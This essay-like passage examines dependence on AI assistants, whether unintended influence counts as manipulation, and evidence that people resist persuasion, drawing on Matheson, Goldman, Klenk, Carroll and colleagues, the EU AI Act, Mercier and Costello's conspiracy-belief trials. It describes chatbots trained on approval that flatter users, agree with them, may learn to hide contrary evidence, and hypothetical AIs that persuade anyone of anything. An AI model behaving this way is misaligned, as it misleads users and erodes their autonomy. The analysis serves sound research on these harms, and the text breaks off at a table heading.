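Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, tried to describe someone who thinks for herself without making the errors that worried Hardwig. He described two characters who fail at this. The Maverick takes nobody's word for anything, so he knows little and makes mistakes that a friend could have pointed out. The Codependent hands nearly every question to someone else and even asks others whom he should ask. An autonomous person manages her own inquiries well. She decides what to investigate, and when to think a question through and when to defer.

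On this account, Hardwig's criticism applies to independence, not autonomy. Matheson cited Elizabeth Fricker as another philosopher who treats the two as the same. People learn from others how to reason and often reason better in conversation, so relying on others in the right ways can make them more autonomous. Hardwig could accept much of this, since he wrote that he chose where to establish his own intellectual autonomy. The remaining difference is partly about words, but Matheson's version makes clear that a person can lose control over how she forms her beliefs while still believing only true things.

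Matheson also argued that a person can endorse her way of thinking and still lack autonomy. He borrowed Marina Oshana's example of Harriet, a woman who is subservient to her husband and likes her life that way. She prefers it because the people around her have reinforced her belief that she is inferior to him, and a preference formed that way doesn't make her autonomous. By the same reasoning, users who are happy to leave their decisions to an assistant may not be managing their own thinking, especially if the assistant's replies helped produce that preference.

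For nearly any question a person wants to investigate, someone else is better placed to answer it. Caring about the truth therefore seems to require asking them, which is a puzzle for anyone who also values autonomy. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, argued that working through a question has epistemic value even when it doesn't lead to the right answer. One possible benefit is having something to compare with the expert's answer.

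### When dependence is sound

These philosophers disagree about how far deference should go, but their accounts suggest four conditions that make it safer to depend on a source:

- The source has a track record that someone can check. Without one, a novice has little to go on except the source's manner.
- The source's errors are independent of the novice's own. A source that shares her mistakes will confirm them, and a second source that shares the first one's mistakes is no use as a check.
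- Somebody competent can catch the source's errors, and the source improves as a result. Hardwig's physicists could rely on numbers they had not worked out because colleagues argued over the analysis before publishing it.
- The novice can leave. Zagzebski's test compares trusting the authority with the alternative, and the result of that comparison can change. Someone with no other source, or who can't bear to be without this one, won't be able to act on the change.

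The novice doesn't have to check all this herself. A patient who chooses a surgeon by the surgeon's track record, for instance, relies on the hospital that keeps the record and on other surgeons who review it. But if none of the conditions holds, a novice has no way to discover whether her trust is, or later becomes, misplaced.

### Signs that lose their value

According to the argument from dependence, people judge whether a source meets these conditions by signs such as confidence, fluency and agreement with what they already know. These signs are informative as long as people who know a subject show them more often than people who don't. Selection for approval rewards the signs themselves, so they become common in replies whether or not there is knowledge behind them. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, as in the clinic that taught its rushed doctors a patient manner. Users who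 rely on the source also think less for themselves and consult fewer other people, so they may lose the skills or independent evidence that would have shown them it was unreliable.

Some of Goldman's five kinds of evidence fail more than others in such a case, and the arguments a source gives are among the most vulnerable. Goldman cited a warning by Scott Brewer that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as in courts that hear paid witnesses. Training on ratings has a similar effect because it rewards a convincing manner with higher scores. Goldman's better sign, an expert's ability to answer objections that defeat her rival, also weakens because a language model can produce a reply to almost any objection. If a novice stages a debate between two assistants, neither is likely to run out of answers.

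Agreement among several assistants loses its value if they agree because their developers trained them on similar data and ratings, which makes them more like the guru's followers than like independent experts. An assistant's agreement with a user also loses its value if it agrees because she has told it what she thinks, as the flattering bot does in the models of constant agreement.

How often an assistant disagrees with a user limits how much more accurate it can be than she is. If she is right about 60% of questions of a certain kind, and the assistant gives a different answer on only 5% of them, it can't be right about more than 65%. An expert who was right 90% of the time would have to disagree with her on at least 30% of the questions. On difficult questions, frequent agreement therefore means that the assistant can be only a little better than the user, even though it may feel to her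 like a sign of quality.

Credentials are better evidence, as long as the people who award them test for accuracy rather than charm. An exam marked by specialists can do this, though it may not cover the questions that users ask. A league table based on users' votes would add little, because it relies on the same judgement that is in doubt. Doubts about credentials aren't new. Goldman himself pointed to research that questioned the expertise of mental-health professionals despite their many credentials.

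The fourth test is whether the adviser has an interest in the answer. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Readers who know who paid for a report can allow for the bias. A chatbot company has an obvious interest in keeping its customers, but neither the company nor the program has any stake in whether a particular woman's partner is manipulating her, so she may reasonably conclude that the answer is impartial. The bias comes from what she and users like her prefer to hear, so she would have to treat her own wishes as the conflict of interest. Comparing several assistants might not reveal the bias either, if they all learned from similar ratings. Goldman noted the same difficulty with biases that affect a whole profession.

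Track records are most reliable on questions with a clear test, such as whether code runs. But a good record on such questions may lead people to trust the same assistant on questions where nobody can check its advice and where ratings did more to shape that advice. The record may also belong to an earlier version, since an assistant can change overnight in a way that a surgeon seldom does. OpenAI's April 2025 update, later withdrawn, made an assistant noticeably more sycophantic under the same name.

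Human experts also succeed partly by pleasing people, so the argument applies to them too. Patients choose kindly doctors, and broadcasters invite confident guests. But many experts also have to satisfy colleagues who are hard to charm and can read what they publish. A chatbot's private advice has no such audience unless the user shows it to somebody. The argument is also weaker when developers reward accuracy heavily, since the signs then keep some of their connection to knowledge. The argument gives users a reason to put less weight on a source's manner, but doesn't show that the source is wrong.

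### Lost skill and lost autonomy

A driver who has used satellite navigation for ten years may no longer be able to find her way with a map, but that skill is perhaps all she has lost. She still chooses where to go, notices if the directions take her to the wrong town, and can buy another device or ask a passer-by.

An experienced editor might accept every change her software suggests because she no longer trusts her own ear. She still has the skill to do the work, but she has lost autonomy because she has stopped deciding when her judgement should count. Matheson's Codependent is an extreme case, since he may be able to answer many of the questions he passes on to others.

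The two losses become connected when the lost skill was needed to check the source. The driver doesn't need to read maps to know whether she has arrived. But someone who always asks an assistant whether an argument is sound may gradually become worse at judging arguments, which is the skill she needs to notice a bad answer. She then can't judge well whether to stop using the assistant, because she can't tell that its answers have become worse.

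Suppose a bookkeeper lets a program make thousands of entries and checks 20 of them at random each month. If 10% of the entries are wrong and she recognises every error she sees, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If she is so out of practice that she recognises only one error in five, the chance falls to 33%. She can therefore safely delegate nearly all of the work if she stays practised at checking, which matters more than how much she delegates.

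One person's loss of a skill may not matter if others still have it and their warnings reach her. None of Hardwig's 99 physicists could check the whole experiment, but each part had somebody who could check it. Most people can cross bridges safely without knowing any bridge engineering because inspectors know it. The danger is greater when an entire profession hands its checking to the same kind of system, or when the answer is personal and private, so nobody qualified to check it ever sees it. Trials are needed to find out whether assistants weaken people's skills. In these trials, a lower score without the tool would show a lost skill, but further evidence would be needed to show that the person had lost the ability to catch the tool's mistakes.

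### Designing a source worth depending on

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and six colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research ask what AI systems would need to deserve this kind of reliance. They define an epistemic AI agent as a system that pursues, without continuous human input, goals such as gathering knowledge, and whose actions change what people know. Such a system might run experiments, write news reports or advise people on their lives.

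The proposal requires three things of these agents. They should demonstrate competence, for instance in tests supervised by specialists before release. They should make falsifiable claims, which here means showing their evidence and stating what would make them abandon a conclusion. They should also behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, by telling the truth, admitting the limits of their knowledge and revising their beliefs. The first requirement would help establish a track record, and the other two would make errors easier to correct.

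Marchal and colleagues acknowledged that the second requirement is hard to meet, because the reasoning current models display may be a plausible story about an answer they would have given anyway. They also cited research in which people trusted a system too much merely because it offered an explanation. An audit trail could then become another sign of trustworthiness that people accept without good reason. The same worry applies to the part of the proposal about agents that know more than any human, because examiners would have to judge their reasoning by qualities such as plausibility, internal consistency and testability. Testability gives the most protection of these, because the test can take place outside the conversation.

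The researchers want agents to support users' reasoning without replacing it, so that people's skills don't weaken. For example, an agent might ask a student what she thinks of the structure of her notes, if she wants that kind of help, instead of offering to turn them into a finished essay. But users may find such questions unhelpful or pedantic, which the researchers describe as a direct conflict between user satisfaction and epistemic responsibility. They also give the example of someone who wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat. A detailed, uncritical account would satisfy his curiosity but might also make the theory look more respectable.

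Marchal and colleagues suggested that agents should refuse a few things outright, such as content that incites violence, and otherwise add context by default and leave the user in control. This is a reasonable compromise for a single conversation, but training on ratings will still favour the finished essay over questions if students prefer it. Developers would have to reward the questions separately and accept some loss of approval.

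They would also need to decide when the questions are worth the annoyance. Hardwig's argument implies that people are often right to want only the answer, and an agent that made every user work for it would be treating them all as students. Questions are easier to justify when a user will later need the skill to judge the agent's own answers, as a student learning to assess evidence will. Someone who needs a polite letter to her landlord probably won't.

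## Whether influence that nobody intends is manipulation

The woman who asked a chat assistant about her partner's silence may come away believing that he manipulates her. Whether the assistant has manipulated her too depends on what manipulation is. Some philosophers hold that it requires an intention to manipulate, and nobody meant to mislead her. Others think it requires only indifference to whether the person being influenced sees good reasons, and a system without intentions might meet that condition.

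### Hidden influence with a purpose

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defined manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting her. A persuader offers reasons to consider and a coercer leaves only one sensible option, but in both cases the target usually knows what is happening. People who discover that they were manipulated feel that someone was controlling them without their knowledge.

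Susser and colleagues give the example of an online advertisement with a doctor's contact details. It is unlikely to manipulate anyone if it appears on a health website. But suppose the doctor is a psychiatrist, and the advertiser shows it only to people it suspects are depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. Susser and colleagues would condemn this as manipulative, presumably even if some of those people needed a psychiatrist.

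If manipulation didn't require intent, too much might count as manipulation. Sunshine can put a shopper in such a good mood that she buys a car she can't afford. She doesn't notice the influence, and it works through a weakness in her judgement, but the sun hasn't manipulated her. Someone who holds the intent view can say that a training procedure that happens to produce flattering replies is more like the sun than an advertiser. It has bad effects, and the developers may be at fault for not preventing them, but nobody has used the people being flattered for their own ends.

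The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* suggests why intent seems central to manipulation. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, people attribute the press to Bob's will instead of hers. The flattering assistant's influence comes from a training procedure, and nobody intended it as Bob intended his lie. The essay treats these intuitions as scientifically inaccurate because everyone's desires, including Bob's, have earlier causes. Distinguishing lies from accidents could still be useful, since the threat of punishment can deter liars.

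The designer's intent might also count as the system's. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues for this and discusses a companion chatbot whose advertising promises a real emotional connection. If the designers built the program to keep that promise, a user's feeling of friendship is a result they intended. The argument works less well for the woman's belief about her partner. Her assistant's developers wanted replies that users would like, which is different from wanting her to believe something false. The paper acknowledges that intention becomes more complicated when a system acts independently of its designer.

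Susser and colleagues' account of harm also fits cases without intent. They argued that manipulation harms people's autonomy by leading them to act towards ends they haven't chosen or for reasons that aren't their own. On their account, someone is harmed even when a well-meaning manipulator secretly gets her to eat better and work harder, because she no longer understands her own choices. If a system's flattering replies lead a woman to leave her partner for reasons she would reject on reflection, her autonomy suffers in the same way. A defender of the intent view can accept this and still reserve the word "manipulation" for cases with a manipulator, just as we call an attacker's push an assault but not a slip on ice that breaks the same bone.

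### Influence that is careless about reasons

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk rejected the idea that manipulation has to be hidden. He borrowed an example in which Mike doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. Mike repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. This seems manipulative even if Janice knows exactly what he is doing.

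Klenk also described a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride by asking him to imagine what his colleagues will think. If manipulation must be hidden, this appeal stops being manipulation as soon as the buyer sees through it. Klenk found this implausible, because whether the salesman acted manipulatively should depend on what he did, not on how alert the buyer was. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this objection, since they distinguish attempting to manipulate someone from succeeding and would say that the salesman tried and failed.

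Klenk proposed instead that manipulation is careless influence. On his definition, a person M aims to manipulate a person S if and only if:

1. M aims for S to do, think or feel something by using some method, and
2. M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Under Klenk's definition, a salesman who sincerely believes that a car suits the buyer still acts manipulatively if he appeals to the buyer's pride because that sells cars, without caring whether it helps the buyer see why the car is a good choice. The definition also covers many parents of small children, who often choose whatever method will get a child to put on a coat. Klenk accepted this because he used "manipulation" as a neutral term and thought such manipulation was often permissible.

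The idea resembles the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit in *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt's bullshitter chooses his words for their effect and doesn't care whether they are true, whereas a liar pays attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it. The bullshitter may therefore say something true by luck. Klenk's manipulator is instead indifferent to whether his target sees reasons. Mike may care very much that what he tells Janice about her parents' fear is true, in which case he manipulates her without bullshitting. Frankfurt's bullshitter also intends to hide that he isn't trying to describe things correctly, and a training procedure has no such intention to deceive.

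In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk applied his view to people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. Unlike deceivers, they needn't want anyone to believe something false, but they don't choose the story for the reasons it gives. By then he preferred "indifference" to "carelessness", which wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy. Many plan with great care and are indifferent only to whether they reveal reasons.

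Klenk's definition still requires someone who aims at an effect. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) removes this requirement by considering the function of the means of influence. On this reading, influence directed at a goal is manipulative to the extent that its means does not have the function of revealing reasons. Purely accidental influence, like the effect of sunshine on the shopper, still doesn't count. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* also sets accidental influence aside, and treats recommender systems and generative AI as sources of non-accidental influence.

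This reading fits selection for approval well. Flattering replies survive training because they win approval, so winning approval is their function on the account Nguyen borrowed. However, clear, correct explanations that users like survive for the same reason. If having this function were enough to make a reply manipulative, everything such a system produced would be manipulation, including its best answers.

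Klenk's explanation that a manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons suggests a way to separate these cases. For a trained system, one can ask whether a reply of this kind would still have earned high ratings if it had given users no good reason to accept it. An explanation of a programming error would probably have lost its high ratings if the repair had failed, whereas praise for a bad business plan would have kept them. Researchers could test this roughly by removing the reasoning from replies while keeping the tone, and checking how far the ratings fall.

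### Four features of manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identified four features that existing definitions of manipulation combine in different ways: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They did not try to settle on a single definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence someone in a certain way if doing so increases its reward during training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, as Evans and Kasirzadeh did to study user tampering. The diagram has different kinds of boxes for the system's decisions, important facts about the world, and the reward, with arrows showing what affects what. The system has an incentive to control a fact if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that fact, to its reward.

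For a video feed, such a path might be:

today's recommendation → tomorrow's tastes → tomorrow's watch time → reward.

If the system's reward depends only on how long the viewer watches the current clip, this path is broken because tomorrow's watch time doesn't affect the reward. The test is easy once the diagram exists, but drawing it can be hard. For example, someone has to decide whether a viewer's beliefs and preferences belong in separate boxes, though the system may not represent them separately. Even if the diagram shows an incentive, the system may not act on it, perhaps because it has too little data or has settled on another way to earn rewards.

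Carroll and colleagues defined *intent* without assuming that a system has a mind. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if it makes sense to describe it as working out how that behaviour will affect one of its goals. They also discuss Ashton's definition, which draws on criminal law and requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it. These conditions are hard to check in a language model because researchers can't easily read its predictions about the world.

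A more practical way to test for intent is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether it adapts. Suppose developers prevent a chatbot from praising users. If praise was only a habit, its replies will become plainer, but if it plans to win approval, it may start agreeing with users' opinions instead. If manipulation didn't require intent, a single harmful action that a system tried at random while learning could count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues stressed that attributing intent to a system in this sense doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

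*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues thought that manipulation probably requires it. If she knows about the influence and accepts it, they would call it persuasion, and if she knows but doesn't accept it, coercion. Janice's case doesn't fit this division easily. She knows about her father's pressure and may resent it, but she could still go to New York, so "coercion" seems too strong. It is also unclear what has to be hidden. A viewer may know that software chooses her videos without knowing how developers trained it or why it chose this one.

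The last feature is *harm*, which requires a comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared. Hidden influence isn't always harmful in this sense. If a country makes organ donation the default, many more people register, largely because changing a default takes effort. Some would still object that such a policy bypasses people's deliberation, which they regard as a harm in itself.

### A feed, a chatbot and a salesman

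The table applies the four features to a feed that ranks videos by watch time, a chatbot that flatters its users, and Klenk's car salesman.

| | Watch-time feed | Flattering chatbot | Car salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, and to change tastes too if later watch time counts | Yes, if training rewarded approval | Yes, if he earns a commission |
| Intent | Doubtful if it only sorts predictions; more plausible if it plans ahead | Unclear without a test of whether it adapts | Yes |
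| Covertness | High, since viewers rarely know why a clip appears | Partial, since the praise is visible but its cause isn't | Partial, since his aim is obvious but the appeal to pride may not be |
| Harm | Depends on what the viewer would have done instead | Depends on what the user comes to believe and do | None if the car suits the buyer and he can afford it |

Whether a feed can be said to intend its influence depends heavily on its design. Carroll and colleagues described a recommender that draws people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent so many hours on it rather than because they still enjoy it. A program that sorts clips by predicted watch time could produce this pattern without planning anything. A program that learns to start a series with its best episodes, because viewers who finish three episodes usually finish thirty, is closer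 to having intent in the functional sense.

The chatbot's incentive existed during training. It may receive no reward when it flatters the woman, just as a dog may beg at a table where nobody feeds it. Its flattery could be a habit or the result of a process that works out what she wants to hear. Both produce the same sentence on her screen, so a single transcript often isn't enough to tell them apart.

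Susser and colleagues' definition clearly covers only the salesman, and only if the buyer doesn't notice the appeal to his pride. Klenk's definition covers the salesman whether or not the buyer notices. The functional version can also cover the feed and the chatbot, to the extent that their outputs would have been selected even if they had revealed no reasons. The salesman is therefore the clearest manipulator on all these accounts, but he may do the least damage of the three, because his customers usually meet him once and know what he wants.

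### The baseline problem

The harm entries in the table need a standard for telling bad influence from good. Even people who agree about intent need one, because teachers and friends also try to change what others think. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. But it also lists separating harmful manipulation from legitimate influence as a difficulty.

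Dai raised this problem in the discussion of the superintelligent messiah. He argued that no objective standard separates manipulation from education, so the people who supervise an AI system have to rely on their own views. He imagined someone who asks an AI to help him survive. The AI converts him to a religion, which he didn't ask for, because a church would give him a support group, and the supervisor lets this pass as religious education.

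An obvious baseline is what the person would have thought if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues discussed attempts to estimate such "natural shifts" for users of recommender systems. But some users would have become more polarised without the recommender, and it is unclear why that should be the standard for judging it. "Without the recommender" could also mean a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Treating every departure from the baseline as manipulation would also classify ordinary teaching, such as a mathematics tutor's, as manipulation.

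Other proposals judge the influence by its results or by what the person thinks of it. Each captures something important, but each has counterexamples.

Under an accuracy standard, influence is acceptable if it makes people's beliefs more accurate. Suppose a man tries to stop a friend from boarding a plane by telling her about recent crashes. The standard would rule this out if she ends up overestimating the danger. Every crash he mentions may be real, as Carroll and colleagues noted, so checking each statement would not be enough. But the standard would allow a salesman to flatter a customer into believing that a car is reliable, if the car is in fact reliable, even though he gives her no reason to believe it. The standard also offers little help with changes in values, because it is unclear what it would mean for a value to be wrong, a question that a commenter put to Dai.

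A person's being glad of an influence afterwards is not enough to make it acceptable. The *Empowerment* essay points out that a brainwashed person would by definition be happy about the brainwashing, and suggests that people should ideally judge the influence in advance. That test avoids the problem with brainwashing but could wrongly rule out some education. A teenager who hates opera might refuse a course that would teach him to love it, yet if he took the course and changed his mind, nobody would have manipulated him.

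**Endorsement with full knowledge of the process.** A stricter test is whether the person would still approve if she knew exactly how the influence worked. An advertiser who chose her worst hour of the day would fail this test if she would object on learning of it. But *The limits of corrigibility* (Stuart Armstrong, 2018) describes an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour of conversation. She could read the transcript and an accurate account of how the AI chose its words, and still approve, because the conversation had also persuaded her that this was a good way to learn. Armstrong also considers what a person would conclude after reflecting for an unlimited time in good conditions, but he doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result, since a real person given infinite time might go mad.

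If we accepted all influence that leaves people able to change their minds, we would exclude especially dangerous influence but still allow a good deal of manipulation. The ability to revise a belief matters for premise 5, because someone who keeps it may recover from being misled. But ordinary tricks often leave that ability intact. The man who bought a car out of pride may see his mistake the next day, but the salesman still manipulated him.

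Another proposal looks at the system instead of the person. An AI could supply relevant information without optimising for what people end up wanting. The *Empowerment* essay rejects this for its purposes, because an AI that takes no account of what people end up believing will explain difficult ideas badly. A good teacher, by contrast, notices where a student is confused and looks for a better explanation.

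The proposal has another weakness when nobody intends the influence. The flattering bot in Chandra and colleagues' model is not designed to promote a particular answer, so it would pass a test for hidden agendas even though it can produce false beliefs. A test designed to catch propagandists may therefore miss systems that are optimised for approval and favour no particular opinion.

None of this makes the distinction between manipulation and education arbitrary. People can agree about clear cases without a formula that covers every case, as they do with baldness. But a developer who wants to train a system not to manipulate has to turn the distinction into instructions or scores, and any standard the system can meet too easily becomes another proxy. The *Empowerment* essay adds that people tend to say "counsel" when they like an influence and "manipulation" when they don't. If so, training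 a system on people's judgements of manipulation could teach it to influence them in ways they like.

### Purpose and effect in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use certain techniques with the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. A company can therefore be responsible for an effect that was never its objective.

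Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, examined the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, before the Act was finalised. Its ban on manipulative systems had several conditions besides the distortion of behaviour. The system had to use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and cause her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that caused or was likely to cause significant harm to her or to others.

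The phrase "or the effect" extends the draft to unintended results, but "purposefully" partly limits this because it applies to the technique. A company that deliberately used a manipulative technique could therefore fall under the draft even if it never wanted to distort anyone's decisions. It is less clear whether a technique can be purposeful if it emerged from training and nobody chose it. Franklin and colleagues proposed using Carroll and colleagues' functional notion of intent, under which a system could use purposefully manipulative techniques that its developer had not planned. Under the ordinary meaning of "purposefully", a person would need to have had a purpose in using the technique.

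Unintended influence might also be covered as a subliminal technique, since the word "purposefully" did not apply to those techniques. Traditionally, a subliminal message is one that people don't consciously perceive, such as an image shown for a few milliseconds. Franklin and colleagues preferred a broader definition, under which people may perceive the message but are unlikely to notice how it influences them or affects their judgement. This could cover some flattery, although the definition still refers to techniques that aim to influence behaviour.

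Under the draft's wording, the woman whose assistant encouraged her to leave her partner would also have to show that she would otherwise have stayed, which is the legal version of the baseline problem, and that the harm was significant. If she only came to think worse of her partner and did nothing about it, the assistant would have affected a belief without clearly distorting her behaviour. Franklin and colleagues wanted the Act to cover distorted preferences as well, partly because a change in what someone wants may not affect their behaviour until much later.

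Other areas of law also differ on whether intent is required. Carroll and colleagues noted that market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws on deceptive trading don't require intent, but courts still treat proof of it as important evidence. Companies that use software to decide what each customer sees may leave no such evidence, because nobody wrote down a plan to mislead them.

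### What depends on the word

Whether people call unintended influence manipulation affects whom they blame, and for what. If a developer deliberately trained an assistant to turn people against their partners, its users could reasonably resent being used. If the developer merely failed to foresee the effect, they could accuse it of negligence, which is usually a lesser charge. Some cases fall in between. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argued that a manipulator needs only to intend some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. A company that learns its assistant misleads people, but leaves it unchanged because users like it, comes close to this description even if it never intended to mislead anyone.

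Whether the influence counts as manipulation matters less to the harm. The woman's belief about her partner is as false, and the end of the relationship as painful, whether or not anyone planned it. Most remedies don't depend on the answer either. Developers can reward accuracy more heavily, test for flattery before release or show users where the evidence conflicts without first settling that question.

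Intent in the functional sense can still matter to an engineer. If a chatbot merely tends to praise people, training it to praise less may solve the problem. If it adapts its behaviour to win approval, it may replace the praise with something users and testers are less likely to notice, such as leaving out evidence against their views.

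## The case that people resist influence and often gain from it

If people are hard to sway, as some cognitive scientists argue, a system that searches for whatever wins approval can do little damage. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) reviewed research from psychology and the social sciences and concluded that people check messages against their existing beliefs, adjust their trust to the source's competence and goodwill, and assess arguments critically. In his view, people reject good information more often than they accept bad information.

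### Why people listen at all

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, Mercier made an evolutionary argument that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listeners mostly heard noise or lies, they would evolve to stop listening, much as animals in dark caves lose their sight. Humans rely on one another's words for almost everything, so they must have ways of separating useful messages from harmful ones. *Epistemic Vigilance*, by Sperber, Clément and colleagues, proposed that people have a set of mental mechanisms for this, which guard against accidental as well as deliberate misinformation. Accidental misinformation matters here because the arguments above involve no intent to mislead.

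Mercier thinks early humans were suspicious at first and became more open to what others told them, rather than believing everything and growing warier as liars improved. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to where something is, since they live among rivals and have little reason to trust anyone. If human ancestors started out equally suspicious, they could become more open only as they got better at checking what they were told. We would then expect a person who is too tired or distracted to check a message to ignore it.

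Mercier thinks two scares from mid-century America, which suggested that people are easily influenced, were myths. One was that words flashed on a cinema screen too briefly to notice could make people drink more Coca-Cola, a claim he says somebody invented to sell books. The other was brainwashing. During the Korean War, captors starved and beat American prisoners, kept them awake and made them read communist texts for hours, but converted hardly any of them.

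According to Mercier, people first compare what they hear with what they already know. They doubt someone who says there is an elephant in the garden, but a good argument or a trusted source can overcome the doubt. In some experiments, people estimate the length of the Nile, hear a stranger's estimate and can then revise their own. On average they move about a third of the way towards the stranger's estimate, although halfway would be sensible if both people know the same amount. When people can talk to each other, the better-informed person tends to have more influence. People who confidently give the wrong answer to a trick question in logic tend to change their minds once somebody explains the right one.

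### Why mass persuasion mostly fails

Advertisers and propagandists address strangers who have little reason to trust them and no time for a long argument. Mercier therefore expects them to fail whenever their message contradicts what people believe. He points out that leaflets and automated calls have almost no net effect on American presidential elections, and that Nazi propaganda did little to change German opinion. *The evolution of trust*, a strategy+business review of his work, repeats his quotation from a marketing expert who admits that persuasion is "very tough".

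Mercier also puts fake news at no more than 2% or 3% of the information on social networks, and says that people with extreme views read most of it because they already agree with it. Even their sincere beliefs may have little effect on what they do. For example, people who accuse the CIA of mass murder often do so publicly without fear, whereas employees who have seen their boss shredding documents tend to keep quiet.

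Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that writers have exaggerated people's gullibility, but doubts that deception is as rare and unsuccessful as Mercier suggests. Mercier's evidence about elections and propaganda is mostly averages over whole populations. A swindler can make a living by convincing one person in a thousand, which would barely change such an average.

### A source that agrees

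If people test a message mainly against their own beliefs, as Mercier argues, they will accept a message that flatters them by repeating those beliefs. Mercier says that someone who wrongly rejects a correction at worst keeps the belief she had. That may be true of a person who ignores a newspaper, but an assistant that keeps supporting her view can make her more confident in it, as happens in the models of constant agreement.

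Proponents of the arguments from agreement and dependence also reply that vigilance developed in dealings between humans. People ask whether a speaker knows the subject and whether the speaker would gain by misleading them, but neither question exposes a bias that comes from users' own wishes.

Mercier agrees that people now live in a very different information environment from the one in which their minds evolved, and he compares this to diet. Cheap, tempting food is everywhere, yet he estimates that even overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%, which he finds reassuring. The comparison also supports his critics, because a modest daily surplus can cause a serious weight problem over the years.

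The reply about human speakers gives a reason why vigilance might fail, but people can learn to distrust new kinds of source, as many have learned to distrust unexpected emails from banks. Mercier expects audiences to stop listening to anyone who keeps making trivial stories sound exciting. They can do that only if they discover that the stories were trivial. A user who accepts a false account of her partner's motives may never discover that it is false.

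Mercier attributes the success of useless medicines to demand, an explanation that fits the argument from optimisation. Sick people everywhere want to do something, and most illnesses pass anyway, so whatever they tried seems to have worked. Sellers affect which remedy people choose more than whether they want one. Selection for approval works in a similar way, since it favours whatever gives people what they already want. Mercier's evidence therefore supports the claim that suppliers rarely create false beliefs more strongly than the claim that they rarely strengthen them.

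He told 80,000 Hours that he had seen no plausible scenario in which language models made public discussion much worse, though he said he knew little about them. His main reason was that people have limited attention, so another thousand misleading articles would go unread. That argument works for articles, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice is already giving it their attention.

### Influence that gives reasons

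People might also be right to respond to some influences that look like tricks. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing options or changing incentives, for example by enrolling new employees in a pension plan unless they decline. Critics say that nudges bypass people's reasoning, but the philosopher Neil Levy argued in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) that a well-designed nudge gives people a reason, often as an unspoken recommendation.

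Levy discussed an experiment in which lung specialists read about a patient and decided whether the patient should have a scan. When nobody had ordered one, 54% chose to do so. When another doctor had already ordered it, 71% let it go ahead. The experimenters called this a bias, since the patient's symptoms were the same in both cases. Levy replied that a qualified colleague's decision is evidence about what the patient needs, and that it is rational to give it some weight.

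He said something similar about elections, where the candidate at the top of the ballot gains a small advantage. In Australia, an estimated 0.7% of voters just number the candidates from top to bottom. If people treat first place as a recommendation, they are using a mechanism that normally responds to reasons, but it misleads them here because the order comes from the alphabet or a lottery.

Levy defended "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to genuine evidence, in *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017). Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that such nudges respect autonomy. Levy replied in *Nudges to reason* (2017) that Keeling had shown at most that they may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways.

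Levy's view implies that ranked feeds and fluent chatbots are not irrational influences just because people respond to them automatically. Someone who clicks on the first video may be sensibly treating its position as a recommendation. But Levy also holds that a bad default undermines autonomy in the same way as a lie, by giving people bad reasons. If a video is ranked first because similar viewers rarely stop watching it, nobody made that recommendation with the viewer's interests in mind, so she can reason soundly and still be misled.

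Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well when someone nudges them, but concludes that because they guide themselves, a designer can rely on their good reasoning to lead them towards the designer's own goals. A system with no goals can have the same effect if its developers keep whichever presentation scores best.

### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

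The best evidence that machine persuasion can improve people's beliefs comes from experiments by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), they asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A version of GPT-4 then argued against it over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and they found no sign that the effect had faded two months later.

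Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two further experiments, with 2,193 American adults in total, to find out why this works. Participants rated their confidence in a summary of their theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the AI, and the researchers included only those who started at 50 or above. The first experiment used GPT-4 and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The second used GPT-5.2 and added a control group that chatted about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs.

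| What participants received | Average fall in belief (points) |
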